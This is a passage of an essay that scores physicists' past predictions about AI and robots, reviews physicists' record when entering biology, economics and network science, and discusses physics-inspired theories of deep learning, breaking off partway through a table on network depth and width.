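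He also measured robots' progress by comparing them to animals. In *Visions* he thought it might take until the middle of the century to build robots that match dogs, which can plan a hunt. In 2011 he compared robots to cockroaches and expected them to become as smart as a cat, a dog and then a monkey. He told Big Think that they would probably reach the monkey's level by the end of the century, and he used the same kind of sequence in the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018). Nobody can score these predictions, because he didn't name a task that a mouse-level robot could do and an insect-level one couldn't. The sequence also depends on machines acquiring animal skills before human ones, but programs could write essays and solve competition mathematics before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

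Kaku was right that preprogrammed robots would be entering homes, hospitals and offices by 2020, though one was already fetching drugs at a Connecticut hospital when he wrote. He also said it "may" be 25 years or more before any robot from MIT's AI laboratory reached the market. That prediction would have been wrong without the "may", because Rodney Brooks, who worked at the laboratory, had already co-founded the company that launched the Roomba in 2002.

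He was too optimistic about gadgets. In 2011 he said that by 2020 people would go online by blinking, using contact lenses that recognised faces and translated Chinese. Phones can do both, but no such lenses are on sale.

### Forecasts from Moore's law

Kaku's best prediction was about computing speed. *Visions* put the brain at 100 trillion bits per second, about a thousand times the speed of one of the fastest computers then. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 15 years. Allowing some leeway, Kaku predicted that computers would match the brain between 2010 and 2030. A supercomputer passed 100 trillion calculations per second in 2005, and another passed 10,000 trillion in 2011, which was the book's estimate of the total number of times the brain's neurons fire each second.

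Kaku did worse on the physics of chips. *Visions* claimed that silicon components could not shrink much below a tenth of a micron, and that the industry would probably start to phase out the microprocessor by 2020. In the newspaper column, he told AI experts who expected robots to surpass people by 2050 that they had overlooked a few roadblocks, "such as the laws of physics". Manufacturers went below a tenth of a micron in the early 2000s, and the leading AI chips are still silicon. Transistors do have a minimum size, but Kaku set it too high. In 2011 he more sensibly predicted that Moore's law would "sputter" in about ten years.

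Hawking also appealed to Moore's law. In May 2015 he told a London conference that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years", according to Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015). Tech Monitor reports that he based this on his argument about earthworm brains and on computer speed doubling every two years. A century of such doublings would make computers about 10¹⁵ times as fast, far more than the thousandfold gap given in *Visions*, so the law doesn't explain why he chose 100 years. He may simply have wanted a safe number, since the forecast can't fail before 2115. Even then it might not be refuted, because his last book, as excerpted by the Chinese university USTC, made it conditional on Moore's law continuing.

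In the same speech, he predicted, vaguely but correctly, that self-driving cars and digital assistants would "probably pale" beside the achievements of the coming decade.

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, theorizes that intelligent life will spread through the universe and control its final collapse. He expects computers to do most of the travelling. According to *Anyone for eternity* in the London Review of Books, his 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality* predicted that computers would equal human intelligence by around 2030. Tipler (2009), in *But We Shall All Be Changed*, expected human-level AI within two to three decades. He thought supercomputers were already fast enough but programmers were missing "some crucial idea". He also thought a quantum computer could get round this by simulating an entire human personality. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us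 All*, predicted that hackers would solve the problem on desktop machines within twenty years. All three forecasts fall between 2029 and 2039, although he made them over a span of 21 years.

### Kaplan's even odds

Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist, argued in a 2024 talk at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that AI might plausibly be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade (Kaplan, 2024, *Human Level AI by 2030?*). By January 2026, he gave "like a 50% chance" that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years (Wolchover, 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*). He expected AI to write papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed "pretty autonomously". Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, told Wolchover she was sceptical because chatbots make mistakes, and said they were making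 people worse at physics.

*The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, pointed out that Kaplan had made two claims, one about whether AI can write such papers and another about whether it replaces physicists. The second is a question about society rather than technology, since universities might still employ people to teach physics and to decide which papers matter.

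Both parts are still unresolved. Later in 2026, 4gravitons wrote that roughly $1,000 of AI use had produced a significant next step in a theoretical research programme, but added that this was little evidence about field-defining breakthroughs. On replacement, Sarah Demers told Quanta Magazine in September that physicists largely agree that people who sign a paper are responsible for its contents. The American Physical Society expects to publish its policy on AI in spring 2027.

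Kaplan's forecast will be hard to judge even after the deadline. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Kaplan's forecast of 50% will score 0.25 whether or not physicists lose their jobs, while a forecast of 5% would score 0.0025 if they kept them and 0.9025 if they lost them. His score will therefore be informative about him only when compared with other people's, or when combined with scores for many more of his own forecasts.

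### The results

David Deutsch set no deadline when he said he didn't expect language models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but his prediction is easy to check. With that one included, the scores in December 2026 are:

| Speaker | Made in | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler | 1994 | Computers equal human intelligence | About 2030 | Too early to tell |
| Kaku | 1997 | Computers match the brain's raw speed | 2010–2030 | Right |
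| Kaku | 1997 | Preprogrammed robots enter homes and hospitals | 2020 | Right |
| Kaku | 1997 | Industry starts to phase out the microprocessor | 2020 | Wrong |
| Kaku | 1997 | People have interesting conversations with machines | 2050 | Right |
| Kaku | 1997 | Robots match dogs | About 2050 | Too vague to score |
| Kaku | About 1999 | People can speak only simple English to computers | 2050 | Wrong |
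| Kaku | About 1999 | No robot butlers or maids | 2050 | Too early to tell |
| Tipler | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2029–2039 | Too early to tell |
| Kaku | 2011 | Internet contact lenses | 2020 | Wrong |
| Kaku | 2011 | Robots as smart as people | Close to 2100 | Too early to tell |
| Hawking | 2015 | AI far surpasses digital assistants and self-driving cars | 2025 | Right |
| Hawking | 2015 | Computers overtake humans | 2115 | Too early to tell |
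| Tipler | 2015 | Hackers solve the AI programming problem | About 2035 | Too early to tell |
| Deutsch | About 2023 | Language models won't prove the Riemann hypothesis | None | Wrong, if a proof guided by a mathematician counts |
| Kaplan | 2024 | AI plausibly better at theoretical physics research | End of the decade | Too vague to score |
| Kaplan | 2026 | Even odds that AI mostly replaces theoretical physicists | 2028–2029 | Too early to tell |

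Four predictions were right and four were wrong. Kaku made six of those eight, so they are only weak evidence about physicists in general.

Kaku and Deutsch both underestimated how well machines would handle language and reasoning. Kaku was too optimistic about contact lenses, but not generally about robots. He ruled out robot butlers before 2050 and underestimated how soon MIT's roboticists would have a product to sell.

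Moore's law probably made Kaku overconfident about the lenses, because he overlooked that cheap chips don't solve the problem of putting a screen and a power supply on an eyeball. His pessimism about language came from his belief about common-sense rules and from expecting the law to fail. Developers also increased computing power much faster than the law alone would have allowed. Training AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network of 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³, some 600,000 times as many. Doubling every 18 months would have given a factor of about 40. Companies made up the difference largely by running many more chips for longer. Even if Kaku had forecast computing power perfectly, he couldn't have worked out from that what people would learn to do with it.

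### AI researchers' dates

In *Visions*, Kaku mocked Admiral William Leahy, who had assured President Truman in 1945, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy should have listened to the physicists building the bomb. By the same reasoning, a physicist who wants to know about AI should ask the people building it. Kaku did so, interviewing Brooks and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and printing Moravec's timetable.

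Moravec correctly expected robots of 2000–2010 to mow lawns, but he also expected them to act as butlers, tune up cars and perhaps cook gourmet meals. He put robots with a monkey's intelligence in the 2020s and true reasoning in the 2030s, so Kaku's mistake about the order was not limited to physicists. In *Visions*, Kaku also recounts how an AI researcher told reporters that robots would be picking things up off the floor within five years. When a colleague warned him against such promises, the researcher replied that all his dates fell after his retirement.

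The two groups also gave dates for machines as intelligent as people:

| Made in | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Tipler, physicist | About 2030 |
| 1995 | Moravec, roboticist | 2040 |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2029 |
| 2008 | Moravec | 2050 |
| 2011 | Kaku, physicist | Close to 2100 |
| 2015 | Hawking, physicist | By 2115 |

Moravec's first date comes from a *Wired* article recorded by Elon University, and his second comes from Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Kurzweil's date comes from LiveScience's *Intelligent robots will overtake humans by 2100, experts say* (2013). Kaku's comes from *Roadblocks to the Singularity?*, a book review by Carroll (not the physicist Sean Carroll).

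Other forecasters disagreed just as widely. Kaku told Big Think that AI experts at one conference gave estimates ranging from 20 to 1,000 years, and that some said never. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Robin Hanson, who writes about simulated brains, estimated that human-level AI would take two to four centuries if nobody built a simulated brain. Most of the AI fellows in Etzioni's survey thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, if it came at all.

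So far, physicists appear to have done no worse than AI researchers at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. If it arrives around 2030, Tipler and Kurzweil will have come closest. But Tipler would have been right partly by luck, because in 2009 he expected it to come from copying a human mind onto a quantum computer, whereas today's systems learned from text on ordinary chips.

### Which predictions people remember

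Dan Luu, a programmer, tried to avoid choosing only famous failures by starting from Wikipedia's list of futurists. He scored the first part of Kaku's *Visions*, covering all technology and not only AI, and found 3% of the predictions accurate, or 6% on a generous reading. Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, though Kurzweil's admirers claim 86%. Luu graded strictly and alone, and left out everything Kaku said "may" happen. Open Philanthropy describes a more careful method, in which eight experts independently rated 100 old forecasts on a five-point scale. Cold Takes, a blog, assessed the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein more favorably, concluding that they "weren't blindly casting about". Luu objects that this assessment gave credit for vague predictions.

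The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's comparison, 100%, but he mostly bet against other people's bold claims. A high score may therefore mean only that someone chose easy questions. Luu also found that people who applied one big idea, such as Moore's law, to everything did worse than those who knew a field in detail. However, Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, so that comparison also has a selection problem.

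The same problem affects the physicists' record. Journalists are more likely to repeat a date for the end of human superiority than a forecast that hospitals will buy more delivery robots. The record also leaves out physicists who decline to guess, because their statements can't be scored as right or wrong. One example is Hawking's warning on Reddit against people who claimed to know the timing, which came five months after his own 100-year forecast.

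## What happened when physicists entered biology, economics and social science

Most forecasts physicists have made about AI are too recent or too vague to judge, but specialists in molecular biology, animal metabolism, economics and the study of networks have had decades to check physicists' claims about their fields. The physicists' work ranges from founding research in genetics that won a Nobel Prize to an elegant theory that lasted three years.

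### Molecular biology

Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, gave three public lectures in Dublin in February 1943 and published them the next year as *What Is Life?* He noted that most physical laws describe averages over enormous numbers of atoms. A gene has perhaps a million atoms, which he thought was too few for reliable averages. Yet the genes behind the Habsburgs' protruding jaw had survived for centuries. He concluded that chemical bonds hold a gene together as rigidly as a crystal, but in a pattern that doesn't repeat and so can carry a "code-script" for the whole organism. He also expected biologists to find new laws of physics.

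*What Is Life?* Revisited (Nicholson, 2025) traces much of Schrödinger's book to a 1935 paper that the physicist Max Delbrück wrote with a geneticist and a radiation physicist. Max Perutz, who won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of proteins, was harsher. He wrote in 1987 that "what was true in his book was not original", and that most of the rest was already known to be false. In *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science*, Perutz complained that Schrödinger had jumped to the conclusion that existing physics couldn't account for life. Biologists have explained heredity without new laws of physics. Ordinary chemistry could explain why genes are stable, and biologists later found that proteins also correct errors when a cell copies its DNA.

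Even so, James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, all said that Schrödinger's book had influenced them. Some historians suspect that molecular biologists later exaggerated its influence to benefit from his prestige. Nicholson replies that Crick wrote to Schrödinger about the book's importance in August 1953, less than four months after he and Watson published the double helix. The book probably did more to draw physicists into biology than to guide their experiments. Phillips (2021), in *Schrödinger's "What is Life?" at 75*, defends the book as an unfinished research programme.

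In 1937 Delbrück moved to the California Institute of Technology to learn genetics among fruit-fly researchers, and there he began to work on viruses that infect bacteria. In 1943 he and the microbiologist Salvador Luria studied whether the few bacteria that survive such a virus become resistant through contact with it or are mutants that were already resistant.

Luria thought of an experiment to distinguish the two explanations, and Delbrück supplied the mathematics. If contact causes resistance, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the average. If mutations happen at random while the bacteria multiply, an early mutation will leave many resistant descendants, so a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest. In one experiment with 20 cultures, the average was about 11 survivors, but 11 cultures had none and one had 107,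 so the mutants had existed before contact. Luria and Delbrück later shared a Nobel Prize.

### Gamow's code

George Gamow, a physicist known for his work on the Big Bang, read about the double helix in 1953 and asked how DNA determines proteins. DNA has four kinds of bases, A, C, G and T, while proteins are chains of amino acids. In a paper published in 1954, he proposed that each amino acid fits into a diamond-shaped hole in the double helix, with a base at each corner. He counted the possible holes as follows:

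1. The left and right bases are partners, A with T or G with C, so either one determines the other. Three bases therefore specify a hole, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possibilities.
2. He assumed that swapping the left and right bases makes no difference. That leaves two kinds of pair, AT and GC.
3. He assumed the same about the top and bottom bases. There are four ways for them to match and six ways for them to differ, or ten in all.
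4. Two times ten is 20 classes of hole, one for each amino acid.

Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, but nobody knew that number yet. According to Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Gamow took a list of the 25 most common amino acids and kept the first 20. Watson and Crick found embarrassing mistakes in his list and wrote their own, which turned out to be correct. Watson also knew that cells make proteins outside the nucleus, away from the DNA. Crick doubted that a cell could read the same sequence in either direction.

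Gamow's code was overlapping, meaning that neighbouring amino acids shared bases. If the bases are GCATG, the first triplet is GCA, the next CAT and the next ATG. Changing one base would usually change two or three amino acids, but biochemists had found insulins from different species that differed by only one amino acid. Crick also showed that Gamow's particular code couldn't produce some known protein sequences. Someone could still have saved the idea of an overlapping code by assigning triplets to amino acids differently, and there were far too many assignments to test one by one.

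The biologist Sydney Brenner found a way to rule out all overlapping triplet codes at once. His starting point, he explained in an interview with Web of Stories, was that two neighbouring amino acids in such a code depend on only four bases, which have 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences. But 20 amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so at least 144 pairs could never occur. Biochemists had not yet sequenced enough proteins to check every pair.

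Brenner's 1957 paper therefore used a stricter count. The triplet GCA can be followed only by CAA, CAC, CAG or CAT, so each triplet has at most four possible successors and at most four predecessors. If 17 amino acids are known to follow leucine, for example, leucine needs at least five triplets, because four triplets allow only 16 successors. Brenner worked out the minimum for every amino acid from the known sequences. The total was more than the 64 triplets that exist, so no overlapping triplet code could be right.

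Gamow's mistake did little harm and some good. He had turned a vague question into one that people could answer, and he accepted the biologists' corrections. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (2010) calls his early biochemistry naive but credits him with a fresh perspective and with learning quickly.

People who knew the biology made a similar mistake. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed a code that a cell could read in only one way, wherever it started. Such a code excludes the four triplets with three identical bases, because a run of As has no clear starting point. The other 60 form groups of three, such as AGU, GUA and UAG (RNA has U instead of T), and only one member of each group can have a meaning, which also gives exactly 20. But in 1961 two biochemists, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, found that RNA made only of Us produces a protein, so UUU does have a meaning.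 Crick and his colleagues had at least warned readers that the arguments for their code were "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in it".

### Metabolic scaling

In 1932 Max Kleiber reported that a mammal's metabolic rate, the energy it uses per day at rest, rises as its mass to the power ¾ (*Metabolic scaling* (2004)). Biologists had expected ⅔, because animals lose heat through their skin, and surface area grows as mass to the power ⅔. A mammal 10,000 times as heavy as another would use 1,000 times as much energy under Kleiber's law, but only about 460 times as much under the older rule.

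Geoffrey West, a particle physicist, worked with the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist to explain the ¾. Their 1997 paper derived it from the way blood vessels branch. The reasoning is easiest to follow if every vessel splits into eight, although other numbers give the same answer:

1. The vessels must reach every part of the body. Eight cubes fill a larger cube if their sides are half as long, so each branch is half as long as its parent.
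2. The heart wastes least energy if the eight branches together have the same cross-section as their parent.
3. Each level of branches therefore holds half as much blood as the level above it.
4. Capillaries, the smallest vessels, are the same size in all mammals, so a larger mammal needs more levels. One more level gives it eight times as many capillaries but, in a large network, about 16 times as much blood.
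5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass, and metabolic rate to the number of capillaries. A mammal 16 times as heavy therefore uses eight times as much energy, and 8 = 16^¾.

By 2004 most biologists favoured an exponent of ¾, according to *Ecology's Big, Hot Idea*, but they still disagreed about the explanation. Jan Kozlowski and Marek Konarzewski argued that the model was inconsistent and that large animals built according to it would have more blood than their bodies could hold. West and his colleagues replied that their mathematics was correct. Painter (2005) examined a related version of the theory in *The fractal geometry of nutrient exchange surfaces does not provide an explanation* and found that, with its errors corrected, it predicted that metabolic rate would be directly proportional to mass.

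*Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (2008) found that the original model predicts an exponent of exactly ¾ only for an infinitely large network. For mammals of realistic sizes, it predicts about 0.81.

Better measurements haven't settled the matter because the rival exponents give similar predictions. Over a 10,000-fold range of mass, the predictions differ by a factor of about two, while Kozlowski pointed out that animals of the same size can differ more than tenfold in metabolic rate. The evidence is clearer over a wider range of mass. *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* (2022) reports that across about 14 orders of magnitude of body mass, from bacteria upwards, the average metabolic rate per gram varies less than a hundredfold. Under a universal ¾ law, it would vary about 3,000-fold. Some defenders now apply the law only to animals with closed networks of vessels, which is reasonable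 for a theory about blood vessels but means that the law no longer covers all life.

### Econophysics

In the 1990s physicists began applying statistical physics to markets, and called the work econophysics. They confirmed that large price changes are much more common than a bell curve predicts, which Benoit Mandelbrot had noticed in 1963. They also showed that many measured correlations between share prices are mostly noise. A portfolio of 500 shares has 124,750 pairs, and a few years of daily prices are too little data to estimate that many correlations reliably. Investors' standard methods of spreading risk rely on those estimates.

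In *Worrying trends in econophysics*, four economists sympathetic to the field (Gallegati, Keen and colleagues, 2006) praised its work on finance and industry, where there are plenty of good data. But they complained that physicists ignored earlier economics, used weak statistics, expected universal laws everywhere and relied on unsuitable models. In some of these models, people exchange money at random, much as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. The total never changes, whereas a real economy produces new income.

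In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley agreed that money is not conserved, since banks create it through credit, but said that most research groups didn't assume it was. He also conceded that physicists often expected universal laws without evidence, but he refused to take guidance from economics textbooks, which he thought the data had refuted. He recommended that economics students replace some of their economics courses with physics, mathematics and cell biology, and predicted that econophysics would replace standard economics.

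Ormerod, one of the four critics, found in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016) that the field had made important contributions but still had little influence on economists or policymakers, and that its neglect of statistics and earlier work remained an obstacle. Lack of influence doesn't prove that physicists were wrong, since economists may have ignored good work. McCauley's criticism of economics also had some merit. After the financial crisis of 2008, *The (Unfortunate) Complexity of the Economy* (2009) argued that economists needed to give up the idea of perfectly rational people.

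The best explanation of what went wrong is *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007) by Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who trained as a statistical physicist. Statistical physicists learn almost no statistics. They also spend much of their training on phase transitions, such as melting. Near certain transitions, very different materials behave in the same way, so a crude model can give exact answers. This teaches physicists to expect that details won't matter in other subjects either.

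Shalizi's example was the minority game, in which imaginary traders repeatedly choose between two options and those in the minority win. Each trader chooses by looking up recent results in a table. Physicists wrote a huge number of papers about this game, and some applied it to real markets, without consulting experiments on how people make such choices. Finance, by contrast, had so much good data that even crude methods could find real patterns.

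### Scale-free networks

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert tried to explain why a few web pages have an enormous number of links while most have hardly any. In their model, a network grows by one node at a time, and each new node links to m existing ones. Nodes that already have many links are more likely to get new ones:

1. After t steps there are about mt links, and so 2mt ends of links.
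2. A node with k links has a share k/2mt of those ends. It therefore gains m × k/2mt = k/2t links per step on average.
3. At that rate, its number of links grows as the square root of time. A node that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) links at step t.
4. Only nodes that joined before step tm²/k² have more than k links, so they make up a fraction m²/k² of the network.

If m is 2, about 4% of nodes have more than 10 links, and 0.04% have more than 100. The distribution is a power law, and Barabási and Albert called such networks scale-free because no number of links is typical. They reported power laws in the web, a network of film actors and an electrical grid, and others soon reported them in cells and friendships.

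Herbert Simon had already analysed a similar mechanism in 1955, and Derek de Solla Price had applied it to scientific citations in 1976. In 2005 Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of biology, objected to the idea that power laws reveal a universal architecture. Many different processes produce power laws, so finding one is weak evidence of how a network grew.

Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset carried out a much larger test in *Scale-free networks are rare*, published in a journal in 2019. For each of nearly 1,000 networks, they fitted a power law to the well-connected nodes and generated artificial data from the fitted curve. If fewer than 10% of the artificial data sets fitted as badly as the real one, they rejected the power law. They also checked whether other curves fitted better. In the 2018 version of the paper, only 4% of the networks met their strictest standard,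 52% met a very loose one and 43% showed no evidence of being scale-free. The evidence was somewhat stronger for some biological and technological networks.

Defenders replied that the test was too strict. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) points out that no finite network can follow a power law perfectly. It compares small samples of a network with the whole, as physicists do when they study phase transitions, and finds that many networks behave as scale-free ones should. Voitalov and colleagues allowed nodes with few links to depart from the pattern and concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare".

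These are good reasons not to demand a perfect curve, but they don't answer Keller's objection, because a network could pass the looser tests without having grown as Barabási and Albert proposed.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Worked with specialists? | Could data refute it quickly? | Read the earlier work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger | No | Only in part | Some | Inspired biologists, but no new laws of physics |
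| Delbrück | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helped to found molecular biology |
| Gamow | After proposing his code | Yes | Very little at first | Wrong but useful |
| West, Brown and Enquist | Yes | No | Yes | Influential but still disputed |
| Econophysics | Seldom | In finance, but rarely elsewhere | Often not | Solid results in finance, little influence |
| Barabási and Albert | No | Yes, but a large test took 19 years | Missed important parts | Useful model, doubtful universal claim |

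Working with specialists helped Delbrück most, because Luria knew which biological question the mathematics could answer. West still faced a long dispute, although both of his co-authors were ecologists. Specialists can prevent elementary mistakes like those in Gamow's list of amino acids, but they can't supply data that would distinguish two similar exponents.

Quick refutation did more than expertise to limit the damage from mistakes. Gamow knew much less about proteins than West's team knew about animals, yet his theory caused less trouble because Brenner could rule it out within three years. DeepMind took only two years to correct Kaplan's recipe for dividing computing power. But data help only if someone tests the claim properly. People had plenty of data on networks in 1999, yet for years many accepted a roughly straight line on a graph as proof of a power law.

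Failing to read earlier work caused a different kind of harm. Barabási and Albert's mathematics was sound, but they rediscovered a mechanism they could have found in Simon and Price. The minority game is a worse case, because later researchers applied it to markets when psychologists already had evidence against its account of how people choose. But McCauley was right that newcomers who accept a field's textbooks may accept its errors too.

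### How far these cases support a rule

The six cases in the table suggest that an outsider's mistakes come to light sooner when data can refute them and specialists bother to check. They don't show how often physicists who enter other fields are right, because all six are famous, and people have mostly forgotten the physicists whose bad theories of cells or prices nobody read.

Other famous cases would give a different impression. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, working with his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and geologists later identified the crater. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was far younger than geologists believed. He was badly wrong, but decades passed before anyone could prove it. Both cases fit the pattern, but they are weak evidence for it, because someone who already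 knows the pattern can easily find examples that fit.

The three conditions also tend to occur together, since a physicist who works with biologists will probably read more biology. The table's six rows can't show which condition matters most, and they don't show that physicists do worse than insiders, who produced the second false genetic code and much of the economics that failed in 2008. A fairer test would take a random sample of physicists' papers in biology and economics from a single year, match each with a specialist's paper on the same subject, and count how many in each group held up twenty years later.

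## Which skills from physics carry over to claims about AI

Physicists' record in biology and economics is only indirect evidence of how well they judge AI. A more direct test is to ask how much each skill they learn in physics helps them judge it. The skills most likely to help are making rough estimates, working out what physical law permits, fitting power laws, building simple models of systems with many parts, and running large experiments.

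### Rough estimates and physical limits

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts estimated how much longer AI companies could keep building bigger models. He assumed that a computer able to train the best model of the day cost about $100 million, and that each generation would cost ten times as much as the last. Since only about 150 companies were worth more than $100 billion, and the world produced about $100 trillion a year, he concluded that companies could afford two or three more generations, and all of humanity about five. He also worked out that a million of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, at 10 kilowatts each, would use as much electricity as New York City at its summer peak.

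Anyone can check such estimates in a few minutes, which is their great advantage. But the factor of ten is a guess about business, not physics. If each generation cost three times as much as the last, the budget for five generations at the original factor would cover about ten generations.

Roberts then asked how much computing power would be physically possible with unlimited money. A large enough pile of chips would collapse into a black hole, so an AI could not have the unlimited computing power that some people imagine. The pile's mass grows in proportion to the number of servers, N, while its radius grows only as N^⅓. A black hole forms when the radius falls below 2GM/c², where M is the mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. That threshold is proportional to the mass, so it eventually overtakes the radius of a growing pile. For Nvidia's servers, this happens at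 about 10³⁷ chips.

That pile would have about 100 million times the mass of the Sun. Turning the whole Earth into servers would yield fewer than 10²⁴ chips. The limit therefore rules out an infinitely powerful machine, but Hawking and Tegmark were worried about machines that merely outdo people. Roberts accepts that the limit probably doesn't matter to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, however transformative. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that progress could slow long before reaching such limits, so physical limits alone can't be used to predict how close AI will get to them.

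### Power laws and experiments

Kaplan's scaling laws are the best example of fitting power laws to AI. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement before anyone could explain them. Physicists don't always fit power laws carefully, as the dispute over scale-free networks showed, but companies soon tested the AI laws by spending money based on their predictions.

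Roberts told Sequoia Capital that physicists are used to a tight loop between theory and experiment, and that deep learning allows the same. Simon and colleagues explain that this is possible because researchers know the exact equations by which a network learns and can record every connection strength at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. However, Kaplan, McCandlish and Roberts were all theorists. They brought the habit of testing ideas against data, but probably learned to run large experiments after moving into AI.

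### Why small networks are enough

Physicists' most ambitious work on neural networks uses simple models of systems with many parts. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, asked how networks can work with so few parameters. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. A table listing the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe, yet networks with a few million parameters can tell cats from dogs.

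Their answer is that physical processes produce only a tiny, orderly fraction of all possible data. They describe data by the quantity H = −ln p, where p is the probability of the data. H corresponds to energy in statistical physics, and physicists' formulas for energy tend to be simple. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure 1,000 times. Three common features of physical laws simplify the formula for H:

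1. **Low order.** Energy formulas seldom multiply more than four quantities together. If this one multiplies at most two readings, it has about 500,000 coefficients.
2. **Locality.** Things directly affect only their neighbours. If each reading interacts only with the ones just before and after it, a few thousand coefficients remain.
3. **Symmetry.** The same rule applies at every moment. That leaves three coefficients: one for the readings, one for their squares and one for the products of neighbouring readings.

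A network can compute such a formula with few neurons because it needs only four to multiply two numbers. Each neuron applies a smooth curve to its input, and a small piece of that curve is close to a parabola. Since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, adding and subtracting the outputs of four neurons can approximate the product of u and v to any accuracy.

Extra layers save even more neurons. To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications, or 124 neurons. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer would need 2³² neurons, or more than four billion.

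The argument shows that a small network could do the job, but not that training would find it. Lin and colleagues also warn that real data may lack these features, for example if someone records only some of the variables. They expect human writing to resemble the natural data that inspired it, but language may not be local enough, since a pronoun can refer to someone named a page earlier.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that the structure of the data explains much of neural networks' success. But they argue that networks recognise images from relationships among three or more pixels at once, which a formula of order two can't capture. They also note that neural networks do worse than some older methods on tables of data, which lack the smooth regions found in photographs. This supports the general idea but also shows its limits.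 *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, still treats locality as one of two key principles, along with compositionality, the building of complex things from simpler parts.

### The dispute over renormalisation

Renormalisation is a method for finding which details of a system matter on large scales. A physicist studying a magnet might replace each small block of atoms with an average, then average groups of those blocks, and continue until only the large-scale pattern is left. The layers of a neural network also seem to turn fine detail into broad features. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued that the two procedures match exactly for networks built from stacked Boltzmann machines. *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls their paper "very influential".

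In the first version of their paper, Lin and Tegmark called the match invalid and gave a counterexample that preserved a system's free energy, a single number that summarises it, but not the probabilities of its detailed arrangements. Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* that their own method requires a stricter condition, which the counterexample violates. They admitted that a typo in one of their equations might have contributed to the misunderstanding.

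In the version published in 2017, Lin and colleagues argued that renormalisation makes sense only after someone has chosen which features matter. For example, a physicist predicting whether a liquid will burn someone's finger needs to know the liquid's temperature but can ignore the positions of its molecules. Choosing the features first resembles training a network on labelled examples, whereas the networks in the 2014 paper learned without labels.

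de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, tested the idea by training Boltzmann machines on a simulated magnet. The largest patterns agreed with those from renormalisation, but smaller ones differed. They also constructed examples that satisfied the 2014 equations without carrying out renormalisation, so the equations show only that the two procedures are compatible. Their comparison was mostly between one layer and one step of averaging, so it doesn't settle what happens in deep networks. For now renormalisation is a useful analogy. It may not be a close one for photographs, where a detail as small as a whisker can identify a cat.

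### Depth over width

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) uses perturbation theory, in which physicists solve an easy version of a problem and then add small corrections. The easy version here is a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Developers set a network's connections at random before training, and when a neuron adds up infinitely many random signals, their individual differences average out, which makes the mathematics simple enough to solve exactly. But in this solution the inner layers don't change during training, so the network, unlike real ones, never learns which features of the data are useful.

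Roberts and Yaida therefore add corrections that depend on the width n, the number of neurons in each layer:

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

Here p(f) is the probability that a randomly initialized network ends up computing the function f, and p₀ is its value when the width, n, is infinite. The theory includes only the first correction, p₁/n, which is enough for the network to learn features. The corrections grow with the number of layers, L, so the theory's accuracy depends on the ratio of depth to width, r = L/n.

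| Ratio r | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 10 layers of a million neurons | The network learns almost no features |
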